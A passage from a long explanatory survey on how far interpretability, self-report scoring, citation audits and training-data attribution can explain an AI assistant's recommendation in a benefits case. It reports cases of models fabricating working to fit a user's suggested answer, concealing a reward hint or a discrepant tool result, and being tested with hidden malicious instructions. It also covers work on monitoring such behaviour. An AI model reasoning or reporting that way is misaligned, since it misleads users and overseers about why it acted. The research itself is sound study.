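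Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people wrote, while its method for adding emerged from training on the answers. The school method is a good justification for 95, since anyone can check it, but it doesn't explain how the model got that answer.

Another case resembles a hint test, but here the model's internal computation can also be examined. The model had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, which it can't do directly. The user claimed to have worked the answer out by hand and got 4. According to the graph, the model divided 4 by 5 and wrote down 0.8 as the cosine. Its written working then multiplied 0.8 by 5 to get 4, as if it had calculated both the cosine and the answer.

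Several checks supported this reading. Suppressing the features for "4" or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's written steps changed to reach the new one. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the model actually calculated the root of 64 and reached the right answer whatever the user suggested.

An ordinary hint test could have shown that the suggestion changed the answer. Tracing also showed that the model chose its working to fit the suggestion. If something similar happened in the benefits case, the assistant started from the earlier refusal and settled on the full shifts because they supported that refusal.

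Lindsey and colleagues also traced how the model answered a medical question. The prompt described a patient who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, abdominal pain and abnormal liver results, and the model had to choose one more symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances. The graph linked the pregnancy and the blood pressure to features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition that the prompt never named, and linked those features to other signs of the condition. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model instead suggested asking about reduced appetite, a sign of bile duct disorders, for which features had also been active.

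Here the model's stated rationale, that the case suggested pre-eclampsia, matched the graph. In other cases the match was less clear. For a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model sensibly suggested asking about chest pain, but the graph showed only weak links from his symptoms to one of the heart conditions behind the question. The researchers describe their medical examples as simple, textbook cases, and warn against using them as grounds for trusting a model's medical answers without an expert.

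### How much the graphs leave out

These are the successful cases. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases they captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

Some of the loss comes from the substitute model. The largest one that Ameisen and colleagues built for a small test model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, in a test that left out the easiest tokens. When they trace a particular prompt, they add corrections that make the outputs match exactly, but nobody can interpret the corrections. When a request for malicious code had scrambled spelling and capitals, corrections made up almost all of the graph over the scrambled words, and the researchers couldn't trace why the model had refused.

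Attention causes a more serious problem for decision support. The method takes as given which parts of the text the model attended to, and doesn't explain why. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model when the Second World War ended and offered three dates. The graph showed that the model answered B because of features on option B, but not how the model knew that 1945 was correct, which was the interesting part. Similarly, in the planted cosine example, the graph doesn't show why the model used the suggestion at all.

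A benefits recommendation is also a choice between options, and it may depend on which document the model attends to. A graph could show that words from the earlier refusal influenced the recommendation without showing why they outweighed the medical report.

Understanding a graph also takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words, according to Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*. An applicant's file may contain thousands of words.

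### Reading individual neurons

Researchers could avoid the errors of a substitute model if they could read the original model's neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons can describe a model's computation about as compactly as one common kind of learned feature. They used this finding to build a version of circuit tracing that works directly on neurons.

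In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, argued that most neurons were readable all along. One neuron in an image model responded to both animal faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers had long cited it as proof that networks pack unrelated ideas together. Cammarata now thinks it detects pointed shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports preliminary estimates for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model. These count a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, since each can have its own meaning. About 90% of these halves have one main function, roughly 7% have two, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

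Cammarata also returned to GPT-2 XL, an early language model with 307,200 neurons. In 2023 Cammarata interpreted 1.7% of them, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The sampling error is about four percentage points, so the main uncertainty is over what counts as one meaning. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, considers Cammarata's definition too loose. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, calls the work a solid contribution but points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable.

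Nanda's other objection, which matters more for explaining decisions, is that a neuron with a clear meaning on its own can play quite a different role when it is active with others. An auditor who could label every neuron in the benefits assistant would still have to work out what thousands of them did together on this applicant's file, and the labels wouldn't explain attention.

### Turning internal activity into sentences

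Instead of building a graph, other tools aim to describe a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it reads and writes) in ordinary language. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. An auditor might ask one whether the assistant was representing an earlier refusal as it began its answer. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that training an oracle for a model with eight billion weights took only ten hours on a single high-end chip.

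Activation oracles' answers are less dependable. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) reports a test in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that oracles can also develop blind spots for particular concepts after further training. If an oracle doesn't mention the earlier refusal, an auditor can't conclude that the model ignored it.

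Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. The first describes an activation in words, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The score is

1 − (average error of the rebuilt activations / normal variation among activations),

so 1 is a perfect copy and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The trained pairs reach 0.6 to 0.8, which means that 20% to 40% of the variation is lost.

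One of their cases concerns provenance. Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve a sum with a calculator tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the tool's different result. The descriptions suggested that the model worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own figure. A separate trace supported this. Although the model's answer was correct here, a caseworker who reads that an assistant "checked the payment database" would want to know whether the figure came from the database.

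In another case, a user asked the same model for a random odd number, while its instructions contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions did. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and used the difference between the two versions to alter the model's activations, which made it give odd numbers more often. This is stronger evidence than the description alone, because the edit changed the behaviour.

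The descriptions also contain false statements, at a rate the researchers call substantial. For example, a description may correctly identify a text as being about a Korean dynasty but name a source the text never mentions. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and claims are more reliable when they recur over several neighbouring words. The researchers could measure accuracy only for claims about the text, which they could check against the text itself. A reader could easily check "the file contains an earlier refusal" in this way, but not "the model is relying on the earlier refusal", which is the claim an applicant cares about. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the descriptions to form hypotheses and testing those by other means.

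### Scoring a model's report about itself

All these methods require access to the model's internals. A model's report about itself can be tested without such access, because it implies a prediction. For example, if the assistant says it based its recommendation on the employer's letter, the recommendation should change when the agency removes the letter.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, propose making such tests part of training. Developers normally reward each answer on its own. Pres and colleagues would also reward a model when its answers to related questions fit together, including its descriptions of its own behaviour. In the simplest version, a consistent set of answers scores 0 and an inconsistent one scores −1, so a model that fails on 30 files out of 100 averages −0.3. Training then aims for the highest value of

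usual training score + λ × average consistency score,

where λ sets how much consistency counts. They also treat existing ways of measuring whether a chain of thought is faithful, including one by Hase and Potts (2026), as forms of self-consistency.

A model can satisfy this rule by changing either its description or its behaviour. An assistant that claims to assess each case afresh but actually follows earlier refusals could learn to admit this, or it could learn to assess each case afresh. Either change would make its description true, but only the second would improve how it treats the applicant.

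Pres and colleagues acknowledge that a model might become consistent by giving bland answers that never contradict one another, so they would keep the usual training score in the formula. Consistency may also reduce accuracy somewhat. They cite work by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made specially built test models more likely to agree with the user, when it was meant to make them less likely to.

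Under the scoring rule, a report can pass even if it omits a document that affected the recommendation. Suppose the assistant recommends refusal only when the file contains both the employer's letter and the earlier decision. Removing the letter changes the recommendation, so a report that names only the letter passes the test. To catch the omission, someone must also test what happens when the earlier decision is removed. An agency should therefore test the documents a report leaves out as well as those it names.

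### Training an observer

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes how researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a second role, an "observer" that answers questions about the assistant in the third person. The two roles share weights, so the observer can draw on the computation that produced the assistant's answer. The researchers first trained the observer to predict what the assistant would do and to infer instructions hidden from the observer. They then trained it on counterfactual questions about how the assistant would behave if someone edited its input in a particular way.

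The observer answers such a question with a probability, and the researchers run the assistant several times to find the true rate. The penalty is the squared difference between the two. If the observer puts the chance of an award without the earlier refusal at 80%, and the assistant recommends an award in 12 of 20 runs, the penalty is

(0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04.

If the observer had said 10%, the penalty would have been 0.25. A convincing argument earns nothing unless the prediction is right.

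The researchers then tested whether the observer could detect misbehaviour such as lying, cheating on coding tasks, or shifting an ethical judgement to please the user. None of these tests appeared in its training. The scores below use the same scale as the probes, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Who answers questions about the assistant | Average score |
|---|---|
| The observer | 0.907 |
| The assistant, after the same kind of training | 0.877 |
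| The assistant, after general honesty training | 0.864 |
| A more capable outside model that reads the conversation | 0.828 |
| An activation oracle | 0.796 |
| The original assistant, asked directly | 0.776 |
| Two larger models trained on the observer's data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The last row suggests that sharing the assistant's weights gives the observer information that outsiders lack. As a side effect, the training also raised the assistant's score under direct questioning from 0.776 to 0.892, although the researchers aren't sure why.

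The counterfactual stage is closest to what an applicant needs, but its results are more modest. It raised the observer's score from 0.719 to 0.823 when the observer reasoned before answering, still below the 0.907 the observer achieved by answering immediately. The study covers one model, and its test of cheating had only 40 examples. It scored only yes-or-no judgements and didn't check whether the observer's written explanations were accurate. An observer could correctly report that the user's opinion swayed an answer but explain poorly how it did.

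### Is it introspection?

The observer may have learned to predict the assistant from its behaviour, as a colleague might predict a caseworker's decisions without knowing their thoughts. Earlier experiments tried to distinguish this kind of prediction from access to internal computation. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* summarises a 2024 study by Binder and colleagues, who found that models predict their own behaviour better than other models do. That would be hard to explain if they relied only on behaviour anyone could see. But Zeng and colleagues found in 2026 that models trained to predict themselves don't always have this advantage.

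Lindsey used a more direct test, inserting the activations for a known concept into a model and checking whether the model could report it. This resembles a hint test, except that the planted influence is in the model's activations, not in the text. Models could sometimes name the concept, which is evidence that a report can depend on an internal state. However, reporting an inserted concept is much simpler than reporting why one document outweighed another.

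For a caseworker, whether the assistant's report about itself is right matters more than whether it comes from introspection or from a good model of the assistant's habits. A report that correctly predicts what happens when somebody changes the file is useful either way. The source matters more in unusual cases, because habits are a poor guide to what the assistant did with a file unlike those it has seen before.

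### What a caseworker, an auditor or a court could use

A caseworker can't use any of the internal methods today. Even if the agency had access to the model's activations, tracing the computation would take an expert far longer than making the decision. The caseworker could instead ask the assistant what would change its recommendation, and check the answer by rerunning the file with that change.

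If descriptions of activations suggested that earlier refusals influence the assistant, an auditor with the developer's cooperation could check this by rerunning a few hundred files with the refusals removed. An observer could help choose the files. Suppose a hidden influence affects 100 of 1,000 recommendations, and an observer about as good as the one above catches 80 of them but wrongly flags 135 of the other 900. Only 80 of its 215 warnings, or 37%, would be correct. The warnings would help the auditor decide which files to review first, but a warning wouldn't prove that the influence had affected a particular applicant's recommendation.

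The auditor may not be able to rely on these tools for long. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues for the UK's AI Security Institute, draws on interviews with 25 experts and concludes that the properties current oversight relies on are likely to erode unless somebody intervenes. The sources of evidence it examines include internal activations.

In court, gaps in a trace would favour the party that benefits when an influence goes undetected. If the trace shows that the earlier refusal fed into the recommendation, and suppressing the features that represent the refusal changes the result, the applicant has evidence. A trace that shows no such path is much weaker evidence for the agency, because the influence may run through attention or through the part of the computation that nobody can read. Lindsey and colleagues make the same reservation about a simpler case, in which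 a model claimed to have used a calculator it didn't have. They found no sign of any calculation, but they couldn't rule out one that their method had missed.

The court could instead order the agency to run the assistant 50 times on the original file and 50 times on the file without the earlier refusal. If the assistant recommended refusal 46 times with the earlier refusal included and 9 times without it, the applicant could show that the earlier refusal affected the recommendation without needing a graph.

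## Audits of the sources that AI systems cite

A caseworker can't trace a model's computation but can open the documents that the assistant cites. In the benefits case, these are the employer's letter and the guideline. Both are real, and the assistant describes their contents roughly accurately, but its recommendation depended on the earlier refusal, which it didn't cite. A caseworker can therefore find nothing wrong in an ordinary check of the citations and still be misled about where the advice came from.

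### Existence, support and reliance

An auditor can ask three questions about a citation:

1. Does the source exist?
2. Does it support the claim?
3. Did the model rely on it?

Suppose an auditor takes 100 claims from an assistant's reports, each with one citation. Four of the cited sources never existed. Another 24 are real but don't support the claim. For the remaining 72, the auditor deletes the cited document from the assistant's input and asks again. The assistant still makes the same claim in 30 of those cases.

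| What the auditor requires | Citations that pass |
|---|---|
| The source exists | 96 |
| It exists and supports the claim | 72 |
| It exists and supports the claim, and the claim disappears without it | 42 |

A company could truthfully advertise this assistant's citations as 96% genuine.

The 30 citations that fail only on reliance still let a caseworker check the claim, but they don't show where the assistant got it. If the agency changes the threshold in its guideline, the assistant may keep stating the old one while citing the new document.

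*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines a citation as correct if the document supports the statement. To be faithful, the citation must also name a document that the system retrieved and that had a causal effect on the statement. In the paper's example, a user asks for the capital of Germany, and the search returns one page saying that Berlin is the capital and another saying that Berlin has the best nightlife. A model that learned the answer in training may look for a page that agrees with it and cite the capital page. That citation is correct but not faithful, and it looks the same on the screen as a faithful one. The model may also cite the nightlife page just because it contains the word "Berlin".

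A model can also rely on a document that doesn't support its claim. If the assistant misread the medical report and wrote that the applicant can stand normally on four days a week, checking the claim against the report would reveal the error, and deleting the report would show that the report had caused it.

Some systems write the answer first and then search for pages that support it, so their citations can be faithful only by luck. Others read the retrieved documents and write the citations along with the answer. Wallat and colleagues tested a system of the second kind, Command R+, which the company Cohere trained to base its answers on documents. It answered questions using five passages from Wikipedia. The researchers took a short phrase for which the model had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", added the phrase by itself to the end of a different passage, and asked the question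 again. If the model now cited the altered passage for that phrase, it was probably matching words.

When the researchers altered a random passage, the model cited it in 12% of the cases where it repeated the original statement. The rate was 57% for passages the model had judged relevant but hadn't cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for a different statement.

Wallat and colleagues describe this as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57% of citations, which overstates the result. The researchers had altered those passages to induce the model to cite them, so the figure is weak evidence of how often the problem occurs in normal use. A relevant passage may also have contributed to the answer. The experiment does show that a model can cite a passage that gives no evidence for the statement, even after reading all the passages.

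### Links to pages that never existed

The easiest check to automate is whether a cited source exists. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested whether the links in AI answers worked. They looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. An archived copy showed that the page had once existed, and they counted links without one as invented.

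On 100 research questions, the share of invented links ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search to 13.3% for the "deep research" version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two deep research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, together invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for eight models with ordinary search. The Gemini agent accounts for the difference. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5% of its links, a lower share than most of the models with ordinary search.

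Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds. However, they count a real page as invented if the archive never copied it, an error that raises the rates.

The researchers also tested three models with ordinary search on questions from experts in 32 fields. The share of links that didn't work, for either reason, was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's rate in medicine was 17.4%. When given a tool for checking their own links, all three models reduced the share of dead links to under 1%. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the tool but kept proposing links that it had flagged.

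*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in the Columbia Journalism Review, describes a February 2025 test of eight AI search tools by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. Researchers gave each tool extracts from 200 news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and link. A Google search for each extract returned the article among the first three results. The AI tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Of Grok 3's 200 answers, 154 cited links that led to error pages. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 of its answers.

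Few people use AI search this way, and the researchers ran each query only once. But the test measured how well assistants identify where text came from, and an official who finds an unattributed sentence in a case note might well ask an assistant to do that.

### Invented cases in a New York court

Lawyers have cited AI-invented sources in court. In *Mata v. Avianca*, one of the incidents that Rao and colleagues mention, a passenger sued an airline over an injury from a serving cart. Avianca argued that he had sued too late. In March 2023 his lawyers filed a response that cited several nonexistent court decisions in his favour, which one of them had got from ChatGPT.

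Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find the decisions. Judge Kevin Castel ordered the passenger's lawyers to produce them, and they filed what looked like extracts, which ChatGPT had also written. The clerk of the appeals court named in one supposed decision, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, confirmed that no such case existed, and its docket number belonged to another case. In June 2023 the judge fined two of the passenger's lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the decisions after the court questioned them.

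The record was unusually good. Court registers established that the decisions were fictional, and screenshots of the conversation with ChatGPT showed how they had got into the filing. The screenshots also showed that the lawyer had tried to check the decisions by asking ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, and that ChatGPT had answered yes. The record couldn't show why ChatGPT had produced those particular names and facts, but the judge didn't need to know this to hold the lawyers responsible for citing cases they hadn't read.

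The fictional decisions did not affect the outcome, because the airline's lawyers had good reason to look them up. A benefits applicant usually has no lawyer to do this and may never see what the assistant cited. Real cases with invented conclusions would also have been harder to catch, because the registers would have confirmed that the cases existed and someone would have had to read them to find the error.

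### Real sources that don't support the claim

AI systems now seem to misuse real sources more often than they invent them. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked 4,863 citations from AI agents working on biomedical research questions. About 35 of them, or 0.7%, were invented, but 15.9% of the real ones pointed to a paper that didn't support the claim. The share of citations that existed was 99.8% for DeepSeek-V4 but only 84.7% for GLM-5.1, which made up registration numbers for clinical trials.

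*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, the best-known method for auditing the sources cited in medical answers. The tested model answers medical questions and gives links. Software splits each answer into separate statements, and another language model judges whether the linked pages support each one. According to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, an earlier version covered five models, 1,200 questions and over 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. The judging model agreed with doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with one another.

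In the published version, between 50% and 90% of the answers were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support, and so did at least part of nearly half of its answers. Rates for whole answers look worse than rates for statements because one failure is enough to spoil an answer. If the sources support each statement with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, the chance that they support all six statements in an answer is

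0.9⁶ ≈ 53%.

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, journalists rated more than 3,000 news answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists came from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries and worked in 14 languages, according to ASIS International, an association for security professionals. EBU (2025) reports that 31% of the answers had serious sourcing problems, meaning missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, and that 20% had major accuracy problems. Gemini did worst, with at least one significant problem in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. The 31% figure isn't comparable with the SourceCheckup rates because it combines missing citations with wrong ones.

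### Three audits of the same product

Three audits from 2026 examined Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, and reached very different rates of support.

Oumi, which sells tools for building AI models, including ones that check claims, carried out the first of these audits at the request of the New York Times. Webb (2026) reports the results for 1,609 factual questions with known answers in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*. Google's AI Overviews, which then ran on Gemini 3, answered 91% of the questions correctly, but only 39% of the answers were both correct and fully supported by the cited text. On 158 questions that Oumi could compare across versions, accuracy rose from 89% with Gemini 2 to 94% with Gemini 3, while the share of answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%.

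*How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Miami Herald's reprint of a New York Times report, describes an overview that gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum. The correct year is 1986. The overview cited a Facebook post that gave no date, a travel blog that was vague about the date, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years. Google objected that the test questions contained errors and didn't resemble real searches.

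In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) answered the objection about realism by using searches that were trending on Google in March and April. They extracted 98,020 claims from the overviews and found no good support for 11.0%. The cited pages didn't mention 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7%, and disagreed with one another about 1.4%. Some of these failures may not be Google's, because the researchers couldn't read social media pages and often collected weather pages after they had changed.

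The newest audit, *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), is the least favourable. It put 3,611 health questions to Google in September. A checking model judged that the cited pages supported 47.1% of the statements with citations that it could assess. One AI overview told the parent of a child with a bumped head to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages advised.

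| Audit | Questions | Claims with support |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | 89% |
| Webb | Factual test questions | 67% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health questions | 47%, or 57% after correction |

The correction in the last row allows for a checker that was too strict. People checked 100 of the statements by hand and judged that the sources supported 67 of them. The checker accepted 51 of those 67 (76.1%), and 3 of the other 33 (9.1%). If p is the true share of supported statements, the checker should therefore accept

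0.761p + 0.091(1 − p).

Setting this equal to 0.471 gives p ≈ 0.567. The estimate is rough because only 100 statements were checked by hand, and the researchers' margin of error runs from 45% to 69%.

The topic doesn't explain the differences, because Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of claims about health, their best category. They used mostly short searches, while Agnoli and colleagues used long questions written to test chatbots. Xu and colleagues also accepted a claim if any page the overview cited supported it, whereas Agnoli and colleagues set aside factual statements without a citation of their own, which were 20.8% of all statements. A caseworker who follows the link beside a sentence needs the stricter standard, which judges each statement by its own citation. An agency should ask what counted as support when a vendor reports a figure such as "89% supported".

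Agnoli and colleagues also compared the overviews with marking schemes written by doctors. Overviews whose sources supported more of their statements did not score higher for accuracy and completeness (correlation 0.01). Overviews with no citations scored 40.4%, and the rest scored 39.2%. One possible reason is that the model answers mainly from its training and the system finds matching pages afterwards, which would make many citations unfaithful in the sense Wallat and colleagues describe. Poor or outdated pages could produce the same pattern, and the researchers say their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

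Even a source that exists and supports the claim may be unreliable or unsuitable. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) ran 712 questions about politics, health and the environment through four AI search engines, and a detection tool classified about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated. Such tools make mistakes, but a caseworker who traces a claim to one of these pages may have found only another model's unsourced answer. *When fluency outpaces provenance* adds that readers need to know whether a source suits their purpose, including how old it is and which patients it covers. A study of recovery in athletes might support the assistant's sentence but still be useless for this applicant.

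### Deleting documents to see which ones mattered

None of these audits measured reliance. To do that, someone has to change what the model reads. The simplest way is to delete one document at a time and measure how much less likely the original answer becomes:

effect of a document = log(probability with all documents) − log(probability without that document).

Suppose the assistant recommends refusal with a probability of 90% when it has the whole file. Removing only the earlier decision lowers the probability to 30%, so the effect of that decision is ln(0.90/0.30) ≈ 1.10. Removing only the employer's letter lowers the probability to 88%, so the letter's effect is about 0.02.

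Deleting whole documents is cheap when there are four of them. It becomes expensive if the auditor wants to know which sentence mattered in a file of several hundred. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, reduce the cost with random deletions:

1. Split the material into sentences.
2. Delete each sentence with a probability of one half, and calculate how likely the model is to write the original statement from what remains.
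3. Repeat this with different random deletions, typically 32 times.
4. Convert each probability p into log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which unlike a probability can take any value.
5. Find the weights that best predict those log odds from which sentences remained.

The prediction has the form

log odds ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … ,

where v₁ is 1 if the first sentence remained and 0 if it didn't, and so on. The weight w₁ is the first sentence's score. The fitting procedure sets most weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, and this is why so few runs are enough. One of the examples has 98 sentences, so deleting them one at a time would have taken 98 runs.

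Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. It identified influential sentences better than methods that looked for similar wording or used the models' attention. When the researchers hid a malicious instruction in the material and the model followed it, ContextCite ranked that instruction as the biggest influence more than 95% of the time. This result is encouraging for an agency that wants to find an influence its assistant doesn't mention.

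Thirty-two extra runs for every answer may still be too many for routine use. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) proposes learning once how a model's attention relates to the effects of deletions, so that each later answer takes little computation to analyse. Both methods work best with open-weight models, since companies that host models often don't reveal the probability of a given text. An agency using a hosted model can instead rerun the file many times and count the recommendations.

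### Where deletion misleads

Duplicate facts are the main danger. Suppose the file contains the employer's letter and an email that quotes it, and the assistant needs only one of them to recommend refusal. Deleting either document changes nothing, so an auditor who deletes them one at a time will conclude that neither mattered. Random deletions sometimes remove both, but the formula assumes that effects add up, and here they don't:

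| Employer's letter | Email quoting it | Actual probability of refusal | Probability from the fitted formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 90% | 96% |
| Kept | Deleted | 90% | 79% |
| Deleted | Kept | 90% | 79% |
| Deleted | Deleted | 20% | 38% |

The formula gives the two documents equal credit, which is fair, but it wrongly predicts that deleting one would make refusal less likely. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect this kind of failure when many sources contain the same information. They suggest testing the formula on a few deletions that it wasn't fitted to. An agency can also group the documents that contain the same fact and delete them together.

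A sentence can also draw on a source indirectly, through an earlier part of the answer. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old," ContextCite may find no source for the age, because the model can work it out from the previous sentence. In the benefits case, ContextCite might not link "that is more than half of days" to the medical report if the assistant had just written "four days a week".

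Deletion can also change the meaning of the remaining text. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a text says that John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Without the sentence about Charlie, "he" refers to John. Deleting whole documents causes this problem less often than deleting sentences.

A citation can be correct even if its score is low. If the agency's guideline is public, the model may have learned the threshold during training and still be able to state it after the guideline is deleted. The citation would still take the caseworker to the right page. The assistant would also still remark that such conditions usually improve within two years, whichever document was deleted, because the agency can't delete a document from the model's training data.

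## Tracing answers back to training data

The assistant has no document to cite for its remark that such conditions usually improve within two years, because the remark comes from training. Each text the model learns to predict changes its weights slightly. Textbooks, insurers' leaflets and forum posts all change the same weights, and the finished model contains no record of which text changed which weight.

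The agency can at least find out which claims arise this way by asking about the condition in a new conversation with no file attached. If the assistant still gives two years as the answer, the claim doesn't depend on the applicant's documents.

When a claim can't be traced to its source in the training data, the applicant can't respond to it properly. If the claim came from patients who had surgery, for example, an applicant who hasn't had surgery wouldn't know to point that out. The agency can't correct the claim, because it can't replace an outdated web page inside the model the way it would replace an old guideline. It also can't tell which other answers rest on the same page. An auditor can't delete the source and run the assistant again.

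### Training the model again without a document

The equivalent of that deletion is to train the same model on the same data without the document. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) shows how much care this takes even with OLMo 2, whose training data is public. The researchers repeated one published stage of its training with the same text in the same order, but swapped in some documents that the model had never seen, and compared the new model with the original. Training on related material can also raise the probability a model gives to a text, so a raw difference between the two models doesn't show that a particular document was in the data.

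Retraining also takes a lot of computing time. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 hours of chip time, or nearly eight months on a single chip, to check its results by retraining. Developers are unlikely to retrain a large commercial model over one benefits claim.

### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate what retraining would show without doing it. The usual formula is

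influence of z on z′ = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here z is a training example and z′ is the output to explain, such as the sentence about two years. L is the loss, which is higher when the model assigns a text a lower probability. The gradient, ∇L, gives the rate at which the loss on a text changes with each weight. H is the Hessian, which describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change.

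The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, converts the training example's gradient into an estimate of how the final weights would differ if the developer had left that example out. A weight would hardly change where the loss curves steeply, because the rest of the data constrains it, but it could change a lot where the loss is nearly flat. Multiplying this difference by the output's gradient gives its effect on the output. A positive score means that leaving out the example would have made the output less likely.

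Suppose a model has only two weights, the output's gradient is (2, 1), and the loss curves by 4 along the first weight and by 0.5 along the second. A medical leaflet has the gradient (3, 0) and a forum post has (0, 1). Their scores are

leaflet: (2 × 3) / 4 = 1.5

forum post: (1 × 1) / 0.5 = 2.

Without the Hessian the leaflet would have scored 6 and the forum post 1, so the curvature reverses their order.

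The Hessian of a model with a billion weights has a billion rows and a billion columns, which is far too large to invert. Researchers use approximations instead, but they still need a gradient for every training text they score, so they often score only a sample.

The formula also assumes that training ended at a lowest point, where the loss rises in every direction. Developers usually stop before that, and the loss often has directions that are flat or curve downwards. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the standard fixes change what the score measures. Even a perfect score would show only the effect of removing one training example. If a thousand web pages give the two-year figure, removing any one of them would change almost nothing.

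Sindlinger and colleagues also ran a controlled test on small models. They trained one model on a full collection of text and another on the same text without the sentences that mention both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France. For rarer names, they removed sentences that mention either half. They then took the facts that only the first model had learned and checked whether influence functions picked out sentences with both halves.

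On average, at most 35% of the ten highest-scoring sentences mentioned both halves, and the best figure for a model trained on Wikipedia was 26%. With one of the methods, 66% of the top sentences from Wikipedia mentioned only one half. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The methods did better on some grammatical patterns, reaching up to 86% on one.

The full Wikipedia model got about 660 of 3,221 well-covered facts right, and the model trained without the supporting sentences missed only 261 of those. The filter that removed the sentences may have overlooked some wordings. But models also seem to infer facts from related text, and if the two-year claim was inferred this way, there may be no document that states it.

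Results for larger models are not much better. Sindlinger and colleagues report that when Ruis and colleagues studied models with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 highest-scoring documents in only 30% to 55% of cases. In another study they cite, an ordinary keyword search was more reliable than an influence method at finding texts that state a fact. That comparison is a little unfair to influence functions, because the model may not have learned the fact from the text that states it most clearly.

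In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied the method to models with up to 52 billion weights, before the later training that turns such models into assistants. Their results therefore concern how a model became able to give a response, not why the finished assistant chose that response over another, which is what an applicant wants to know.

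*Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) used a related method to trace models' stated confidence to training examples. Some models, especially the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, were influenced by examples that mention confidence but share no vocabulary with the question. The assistant's "85%" may therefore reflect how people write about being sure more than anything about disability claims.

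*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever attribution method supports their claim about the training data. A court that accepted this kind of evidence would be wise to make both sides name their method before running it.

### Searching the training data for the same words

A simpler approach is to look for the answer's words in the training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that does this for the OLMo models, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes their training data. It works in four steps:

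1. Find the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data.
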